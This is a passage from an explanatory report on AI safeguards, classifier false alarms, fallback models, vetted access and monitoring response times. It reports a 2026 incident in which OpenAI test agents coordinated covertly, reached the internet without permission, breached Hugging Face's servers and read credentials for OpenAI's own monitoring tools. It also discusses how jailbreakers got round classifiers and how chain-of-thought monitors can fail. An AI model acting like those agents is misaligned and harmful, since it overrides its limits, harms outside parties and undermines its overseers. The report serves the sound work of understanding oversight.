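where ε is the highest false alarm rate they will accept. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next safe answer looks worse than all those in the sample. Because R counts whole answers, the guarantee covers whole answers too, however many checks each one contains and however strongly the checks depend on one another.

This guarantee holds on average over all possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce too high a rate. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for all but a small, chosen fraction of samples, but it leads to a more cautious threshold and typically needs more data. The same approach can limit missed cases instead, given labelled examples of harm.

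Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on harmful conversations and on solutions to maths problems, counting wrong solutions as unsafe. False alarms stayed within the limits. On average, the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more elaborate statistical method caught more of them but flagged them later.

How much the method caught depended on the score it was given. With a classifier trained for the task, it caught nearly all the harmful answers in one collection. With Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, it caught fewer than 80 percent in another. When scores came from a dedicated checking model, it caught over 90 percent of one model's wrong maths solutions, with a false alarm rate of around 30 percent. When they came from the solving model's own word probabilities, which required almost no extra computation, it caught only about half.

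The maths tests limited the false alarm rate to between 5 and 50 percent, far above anything a commercial service could accept. A limit of 0.05 percent is possible in principle. The formula requires at least 1,999 safe answers, none of which may set off an alarm. The stricter version, at 95 percent confidence, requires about 6,000, which a large developer could easily collect.

Ensuring that future answers resemble the sample is harder. A new product, a new group of customers or a model update can change ordinary use, and the guarantee then no longer applies. A guarantee about missed cases is even more fragile, because attackers deliberately change their methods.

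Monitoring long agent runs requires a way to combine weak signs of trouble over many steps. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a coding agent built on a small model, Ministral 3 8B. The agent attempted all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs. The researchers used 180 of the runs to learn rules and the other 120 to test them. A search program assembled seven rules from 5,356 yes-or-no conditions on the run so far, such as repeated actions and tool errors. The monitor checks at each step whether any of the seven rules holds.

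A single match means little, because successful runs also hit errors. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, which starts at 1. With the experiment's settings, a match multiplies the total by about 1.07 and a step without a match multiplies it by about 0.77, so it grows only if more than about 81 percent of steps match. The monitor stops the run if the total reaches 100 at step 50 or later. A run that matched at every step would stop at step 73.

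The number 100 comes from a theorem about betting. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning $1 into $100, no matter how long the game lasts, so checking the total at every step doesn't add up to a large risk of a false alarm. But the monitor's odds are estimates from past runs and may be wrong, so the full guarantee is looser than 1 percent. It also requires future runs to resemble past runs with the same outcome, whether success or failure.

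In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 13.6 percent. It saved 34 percent of the tokens. With only 22 successful runs, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35 percent.

Of the 32 stops, 29 (91 percent) were correct. But 82 percent of all runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been correct 82 percent of the time. The harm here was only a failed repair, which was the usual outcome. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor had the same false-alarm and miss rates, about 0.2 percent of its stops would be correct. The experiment supports using such a monitor to save money on a weak agent, but it offers much less support for using one to catch rare misconduct.

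### Why missed cases are harder to count

A developer can estimate its false alarms by reading a sample of the requests it flagged. At the 0.05 percent rate in the earlier example, 1,000 randomly chosen flags would include about 19 harmful requests and 981 false alarms, and a few reviewers could sort them fairly quickly. The 50 missed requests are among nearly 100 million unflagged ones, or about one in two million, so reviewers would have to read about six million to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot confidently quantify missed cases on real traffic.

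Reviewers are more likely to find missed attacks if they read requests that scored just below the threshold. But this won't find attacks disguised well enough to score close to zero, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

A second, different classifier can also help estimate how many harmful requests were missed. Suppose one classifier finds 900 harmful requests, another finds 800, and 720 appear on both lists. The first has found 90 percent of what the second found. If the two miss cases independently, the first has found about 90 percent of all harmful requests, and the total is about 1,000. But classifiers tend to miss the same disguised requests, and when they do, the true total is higher. Pairing an activation classifier with a text classifier would probably give a better estimate than pairing two text classifiers, because their mistakes overlap less.

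The usual way to estimate how much a monitor misses is to test it on known examples. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect models cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cheating cases that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The hand-found cases may also be the more obvious ones, which would make the monitor look better than it is. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

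People also have to agree on what counts as a miss. Sharma and colleagues asked attackers to get answers to ten forbidden questions and had a language model grade the results. Nine of the attackers' reports were credited with answers to more than six questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's, but none were credited with more than five when it needed the same level of detail. Some attackers had raised their scores by getting the model to write at great length, and others by rewording questions until they seemed harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to a real attacker than the scores suggest.

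The result of such a test also depends on who takes part. In the paid programme that tested Anthropic's system with two text classifiers, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the programme did find methods that worked across the questions, using considerable effort and automated tools.

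## What happens to a request that is flagged

How much a false alarm harms an honest user depends on the system's response, which can range from delaying the request briefly to closing the account. Developers have at least five possible responses.

| Response | What an honest user loses | What an attacker still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer | Nothing from this request, except the knowledge that a check fired |
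| Fallback to a weaker model | The difference between the two models | Whatever the weaker model will provide |
| Holding an action for approval | Time, until someone decides | Nothing, unless the reviewer is fooled |
| Silently worse answer | Quality, and the chance to notice the loss | A poor answer, with no sign that a check fired |
| Limit on the account | Some or all later use, including unrelated work | Everything obtained before the limit, and perhaps a new account |

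Holding an action works well for agents. The furniture retailer could let its agent pay refunds of up to $100 at once and hold larger ones until an employee approves them. An honest customer might have to wait until Monday but would still get the money. Holding is much less practical for chat, because someone would have to read each flagged answer before the user could. It also fails if the employee approves everything without looking.

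A limit on an account responds to a pattern of behaviour, so it can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. However, it comes only after the pattern has appeared, and it also stops the person's other work. A developer can use the same information more gently, to adjust how strictly it treats each account. Anthropic is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

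### Fallback on Claude Fable 5

Fallback became Anthropic's main response to flagged requests with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners because of what it could do in cybersecurity and biology. To make Fable 5 safe for everyone else, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

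In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users saw a notice about the switch. API customers got a refusal with a reason unless they had turned on fallback (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback. It had deliberately made the classifiers broad, and it argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it built more precise classifiers. Fallback therefore let Anthropic release the model sooner, with classifiers that would have been too broad to tolerate if every flag had meant a refusal.

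How much protection fallback gives depends on the gap in ability between the two models. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8, so passing such a request to Opus 4.8 removes most of the danger. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent, so fallback takes away very little. Anthropic was mainly trying to withhold abilities that people couldn't get elsewhere, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

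The 95 percent figure also averages over very different users. Anthropic had chosen to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would see fallbacks constantly, while a historian might never see one. Users soon posted screenshots of harmless requests that had set off the classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

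### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It covered work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. When the safeguard detected such work, Fable 5 still answered, but gave worse answers.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the methods from the original system card. Anthropic could modify the prompt, add "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or use fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to at least 30 percent of their requests. They were probably heavy users, so the share would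 be lower, but still far above 0.03 percent.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect companies willing to break the terms. A separate argument for secrecy is that an attacker who can't tell when a check has fired doesn't know which requests to reword.

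Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy drew immediate criticism, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, referred to "secret sabotage" and thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly.

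Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI had a different objection. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science.

By June 10, Anthropic had apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic would now let users see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, as it did for requests caught by its other classifiers. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, because Anthropic kept the restriction.

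The hidden safeguard was the least noticeable control on Fable 5, and the only one that users couldn't check or plan around. A programmer who gets a refusal can turn to another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend a week on code that doesn't work, or drop a good idea because the experiment failed.

The safeguard could also make people distrust answers it had never affected. If Fable 5 gave poor answers to 1 percent of requests for ordinary reasons, the safeguard would have caused only about 3 percent of all poor answers, but users could not have told which ones. Users also wouldn't report false alarms they couldn't see, so Anthropic would lose one of its ways of finding its mistakes. Weakening a model in a controlled way is also difficult, and early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures of reasoning.

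Visible checks can remain effective even when attackers learn from them. In an internal Anthropic test, an automated attacker tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks, using up to 400 turns. Whenever a check blocked it, it could rewind the conversation and try something else. It completed most of the tasks on Opus 4.8 but only 5 percent on Fable 5. However, the cyber classifiers it faced were very broad, and a narrow classifier might have been less effective.

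### What independent evaluators could measure

Visible fallback made Fable 5 hard to test, even for professionals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected several testing organisations. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index in place of Fable 5, mostly science questions, and published a blended score.

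Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, one with fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. At least 37 percent of those exam questions, which were written to test knowledge, must therefore have triggered a refusal.

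Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. It passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent where Opus 4.8 took over. (The overall rate was 22.0 percent. With 35 percent of tasks diverted it should have been about 21, so the evaluators may have counted the two groups in different ways.)

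The diverted tasks were different from the rest and possibly harder, so the lower rate doesn't show how much of the difference the switch itself caused. Evaluators could still use the logs to separate diverted tasks from the rest, which they could not have done if the answers had been silently weakened.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to hand over its private questions under Anthropic's new rule of keeping all traffic for 30 days.

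A company choosing a model has much the same problem as the evaluators. A score measured without the classifiers is for a system the company can't buy, and a score measured with them may be out of date after Anthropic next adjusts the classifiers.

### How the classifiers changed

Anthropic first made the cyber classifier stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated an attack. Their report prompted a US government order that took the model offline. Anthropic brought it back on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a figure.

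In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration. If those results are right, blocking the technique prevented almost no harm, so preventing harm is a weak justification for the extra false alarms. The stronger reason for the change was presumably that it helped get the model back into service.

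Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests and calls them a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its controls on biology requests. It replaced the launch classifier, which had blocked almost all of them, with one that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a course.

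Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it did this. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, or list of rules, to describe harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research with both harmless and harmful uses. Without a figure for missed cases, readers can't tell how much of the 85 percent came from more accurate classification and how much from letting more requests through.

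Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. In these fields, requests made for good and bad purposes can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before any output, but not for such blocks in other categories. The charge is meant to make probing the safeguards expensive, and it applies only to these three classifiers because they have the lowest false alarm rates. This implies that by September, cybersecurity had the highest false alarm rate of the four areas. Honest users whom the three classifiers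 flag by mistake also pay. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked request carrying 200,000 tokens of earlier conversation would cost $2, before any discount for text the server had already processed.

### Vetted access

A better classifier can't settle every case, because an honest and a malicious user may send exactly the same request. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
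- high-risk dual use, such as developing attacks on software flaws or testing a company's defences by breaking in;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find;
- benign work, such as debugging.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, and they also block many low-risk ones as part of the safety margin. But security professionals make high-risk requests as part of their everyday work. The legitimacy of these requests depends on who is asking and whether the owner of the target system has agreed, and the text of a request doesn't reliably show either.

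Vetted access involves checking the person or organisation in advance. Suppose one in 20 requests for attack code from the general public is malicious, compared with one in 2,000 from vetted security firms, and allowing a malicious request does 100 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is then worthwhile when the chance of malice is above about 1 percent, so the developer should block these requests from the public and allow them from the firms, even if the text is identical.

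Anthropic first lifted safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. These partners could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give biologists access without the biology and chemistry classifiers, but with the cyber classifiers still in place.

Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1. They are again one model with different levels of safeguards. Vetted users can get the more permissive version through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Liu (2026) applied to the cyber programme and found it similar to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). The life sciences programme is by invitation only, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

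Approval for one model does not always carry over to the next. Organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through the cyber programme could get Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but Anthropic had not added Opus 5.5 to the programme. A security firm might therefore have to choose between a stronger model with all the usual checks and an older one with fewer.

Vetting has weaknesses too. A thief who takes over an approved account gets past the checks, and so does a dishonest employee with access to one. Independent researchers may struggle to show credentials that a large company can produce easily.

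### When the model changes in the middle of a task

Fallback may barely interrupt a user who asks a single question. The user sees a notice, gets a slightly weaker answer and carries on. However, Anthropic's 95 percent figure is a share of sessions, so a two-message chat counts the same as an agent's ten-hour run, which has many more chances to trigger a classifier.

Suppose the furniture retailer leaves Fable 5 rewriting its ordering software overnight through Claude Code. After two hours, the agent opens the login code and finds an old note about a security flaw, which the cyber classifier flags. The classifiers also read files, so this can happen even if nobody types anything suspicious. Opus 4.8 takes over and continues the work until someone switches back to Fable 5. An engineer does this in the morning, but the note is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

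Even a correct flag can come well into a task. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in attacking the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on this benchmark, but after an average of 27 turns.

How much such a switch lowers performance seems to vary greatly with the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 5, with its safeguards and fallback, scored 80 percent. On Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks by typing commands, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's runs hit a refusal, and Opus 4.8 handled the rest of each of those runs. Mythos 5 scored 88 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7 percent.

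If the diverted runs had been typical, and Opus 4.8 had handled them as well as it usually does, Fable 5 should have lost about 1.1 points. It lost 3.7, or about 70 percent of its advantage over Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may have been ones where the stronger model helps most, or the weaker model may have had trouble continuing work it hadn't started. Chance could also explain part of the loss, since 3.7 points is only about 16 runs out of 445. (Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, so ordinary programming would probably trigger fewer fallbacks.)

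Switching models also adds some expense. A server normally keeps the results of processing the earlier conversation, but a different model can't reuse them and has to process all the text again. Anthropic gives customers a credit for this.

An agent running through the API may stop, because fallback there is off by default. The server returns its usual success code with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes could treat this as a finished answer, so the retailer's engineers would have to write code that detects and handles the refusal.

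Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. This is better for a researcher who needs to know that a single model produced all the results. With this setting, the retailer's overnight job would stop at the two-hour mark to wait for an answer, and the rest of the night would be lost.

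## Reviewing activity afterwards and the time it takes to respond

In after-the-fact review, the server records what the model read, wrote and did while the user carries on working, and another system goes through the record minutes or days later. If that system raises a false alarm, a reviewer loses some time, but the user normally never hears about it. A false alarm from an inline check that blocks requests always interrupts somebody, so a developer can set a much more sensitive threshold for review than for an inline check.

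Waiting can also improve the judgement. A reviewer sees how a session ended, and has time to run a large model over the whole record or compare it with other sessions. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the policy page for the company's most capable models, explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. At the furniture retailer, a fraudster might collect forty $30 refunds, each in a separate conversation. Each conversation would look honest, but a program that sorted the week's refunds by card number would find the fraud.

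By then, however, the retailer has paid all forty refunds. Review can only limit further damage and repair what has already happened, so it suits some actions much better than others. Shah and Flynn (2026) write in *Securing the future of AI agents* that Google can review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and fix problems quickly, but plans to block very dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, before they happen.

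### The four parts of response time

When a machine reviews the record and a person decides what to do about it, the response time is

time to detect + time to alert + time to decide + time to stop

Detection ends when the monitoring system first flags a concern. Alerting ends when the message reaches a person who can act on it. That person then orders a stop or dismisses the alarm, and stopping is complete only when the last harmful process has halted. The total time for these steps must be shorter than the time until the harm cannot be undone.

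The deadline for responding to a harmful action varies widely. If a retailer's AI agent issues a fraudulent refund that the bank can reverse for several days, a nightly audit is fast enough. But no review will be fast enough if the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, because the deadline is then about a second.

Agents also do a lot in a short time. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, and 1,000 such agents working in parallel take 360,000.

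| Response time | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 6,000 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 180,000 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 360,000 |
| 8 days | 69,120 | about 69 million |

Most of these actions would probably be harmless, even in a run that had gone badly wrong, but reviewers can't read 360,000 actions to find the few that did damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

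In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, and it had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well OpenAI controls the products it sells, but much better evidence about response time, because OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute.

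| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents began leaving each other messages without permission | Nobody noticed |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity, but testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not have to stop |
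| July 5 | Monitoring raised another alert after an outage | Staff repaired the affected system, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool raised a third alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
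| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident |

Detection took more than eight days, measured from the start of the intrusion. Agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and the alert that led to their discovery came at 12:03 on July 19, about six days after the intrusion ended.

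But OpenAI had also received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion began. Detection and alerting both worked, and responders correctly identified the evaluation behind the activity, but they wrongly dismissed the alert. A test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alarms, which may have made this one easier to ignore.

The company also failed to share information internally. In late May, a team had seen agents exchanging messages, yet the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) criticised the company for letting evaluations continue after the alerts in June and July. He cited findings that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated and about 700 had taken part in the attack, so 1,000 parallel agents is a realistic number.

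All three alerts arrived on a weekend. The last came just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Hugging Face has since improved its own alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Stopping the agents was also slow. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert on July 19, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Two hours after that, one of them created an administrator account. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running and shut it down. The alert was only about unusual requests to an internal system, so responders first had to work out what to stop. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt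 evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of work.

How quickly Hugging Face needed to respond depended on the harm to be prevented. The agents shared their first credentials from Hugging Face's servers with one another 26 minutes after getting them. They took about eleven and a half hours to run commands on those servers and about 44 hours to download private source code. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A response one hour after the first credential theft would have been too late to stop the agents from sharing the credentials, but early enough to prevent the source code download. Hugging Face could cancel the credentials even after they were shared, but nobody can reliably take back a copy of private code.

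### OpenAI's monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most use of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was unimpressed and told Fortune that keeping a close eye on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

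OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system the company announced on August 18. Activation classifiers run on every token the model produces. When they flag something of concern, it goes to automated investigators, in stages that use more and more computing. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. They look for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

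OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule changes the default from continuing a run to stopping it. On June 27, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong, which they couldn't have had because they had already confirmed that agents were using an improvised message board. The rule would therefore probably have stopped the run, if the alert counted as severe.

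The two limits add up to an hour, or 360 actions by each agent in the earlier example. However, they cover only part of the response time. The first limit starts running when the monitoring system registers a concern, so it excludes any time that harmful activity goes unnoticed, and it never starts if the system misses the activity entirely. Neither limit includes the time it takes to carry out a pause.

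In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after using its investigation to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of misconduct might take longer to find.

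Still, a day's warning is far more than the hour the rule allows, so even if the estimate is badly wrong, the system could have prevented the breach by catching the agents' earlier misconduct. If the first alarm had come only when agents took credentials from Hugging Face, they could have shared the credentials before anyone received the alert.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much inference compute (the computing a model does to produce its output) as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves room for about a sixth less of the monitored work. Anthropic's inline check for weapons requests adds only about 1 percent, but it covers a much narrower range of problems.

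A late response is also expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and receive rewards.

The new monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, it was mandatory for all use with tools. These rules mostly affect OpenAI's own researchers, who can explain at short notice what an experiment is supposed to do. The 30-minute rule would be harder to apply to customers. A responder might not be able to tell in half an hour whether a security firm had permission to attack a particular server, and the rule would then stop legitimate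 work.

### What Google and Anthropic disclose

Developers pay particular attention to their internal coding agents because these agents can access valuable code and the systems that train and test later models. An agent that misused this access could damage safety research or weaken the controls on its successors.

Google measures its monitoring by the fraction of traffic it covers, the fraction of misbehaviour it catches, and the time it takes to respond. Shah and Flynn give no figure for the response time, but they report that a prototype has analysed a million coding-agent tasks. It reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes suspicious cases to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to reach the user's goal, with no sign of hostile intent.

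That finding affects how to respond. If an overeager agent has deleted the wrong folder, the user mainly needs the folder back, and shutting down every copy of the agent would do more harm than good. Google also used what it learned from the review to build a live monitor that can respond to accidental deletions by its Gemini Spark agent as they happen. Review after the fact can therefore improve inline checks, even when it comes too late to help in the cases reviewed.

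Anthropic does not seem to have published a target comparable to OpenAI's 30 minutes. According to its August 2026 risk report, as described by the blog ai.rud.is (2026), roughly half of the tokens that Anthropic's agents process pass through a particular monitor at some point. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers. If the researchers reviewed them in one weekly batch, a session would wait three and a half days on average, though urgent cases may well be reviewed sooner. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it.

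Anthropic has published results from a test in which it ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times out of ten, so a single run would catch between 23 and 47 percent of the attacks on average. The attacks were designed for the test, and ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot. Responding to alerts faster would not help with attacks the monitor misses.

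### The case for and against automatic shutdown

OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". As a step towards this, it is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

AI agents can act faster than people can review their activity and respond. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to decide, during which 1,000 agents could take another 180,000 actions. OpenAI's models reportedly carried out the Hugging Face attack in hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks. Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, told Axios that organisations "no longer have time to detect, investigate, and respond before the damage is done" (Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026)).

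The events of June 27 suggest another argument for automatic rules, which apply the same standard at five on a Sunday morning as at any other time. Staff who are reluctant to interrupt a colleague's experiment, or who have seen many false alarms, may explain away a real alarm.

However, an automatic system acts on every false alarm severe enough to trigger it, and when real incidents are rare, most alarms will be false. Someone who wanted to disrupt a service could also set off the alarm deliberately.

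Many monitors depend on the model's written reasoning, which may also make them unreliable. Forlini notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. An automatic shutdown is also of little use if an agent can interfere with the system that triggers it. In the July incident, the secrets that agents read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

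Much of the disagreement goes away if the automatic action is a temporary pause. Suppose a person will decide the case within 30 minutes whether or not the work is paused, and paused work can resume where it left off. An automatic pause must then pass the same test as any other interruption, but the test counts only the harm and lost work from those 30 minutes.

If an experiment would lose $5,000 while paused but could do $1 million of harm, an automatic pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is above about 0.5 percent. If the pause took down a whole commercial service and cost its customers $2 million, the chance would have to be above 67 percent for the same potential harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer could reasonably automate pauses for its own experiments well before doing so for its customers. To automate pauses for customers, the developer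 would have to pause something much smaller than the whole service.

### The price in stored data

Reviewing activity afterwards requires a record of it. Many businesses prefer to leave no record with their AI supplier, and some industries have rules that require this. Eligible customers could choose zero data retention for earlier Claude models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it ended this option for its most capable models, and it now keeps those models' prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The policy also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models, including when customers use them through another company's cloud.

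Anthropic told iTnews, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, that the records help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, and that it won't train models on them. Automated systems review the stored data by default. Customers give up some privacy in exchange for better safeguards, and must trust Anthropic to protect a new store of confidential material. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private test on Fable 5, an early sign that some customers would rather not accept these terms.

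One of Anthropic's mistakes shows how useful old records can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifier for biological risks was off from May 2025 to April 2026 in a system that collected feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people used the system. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a setting meant for internal tests had disabled both the blocking and the logs that would have marked suspicious conversations for review.

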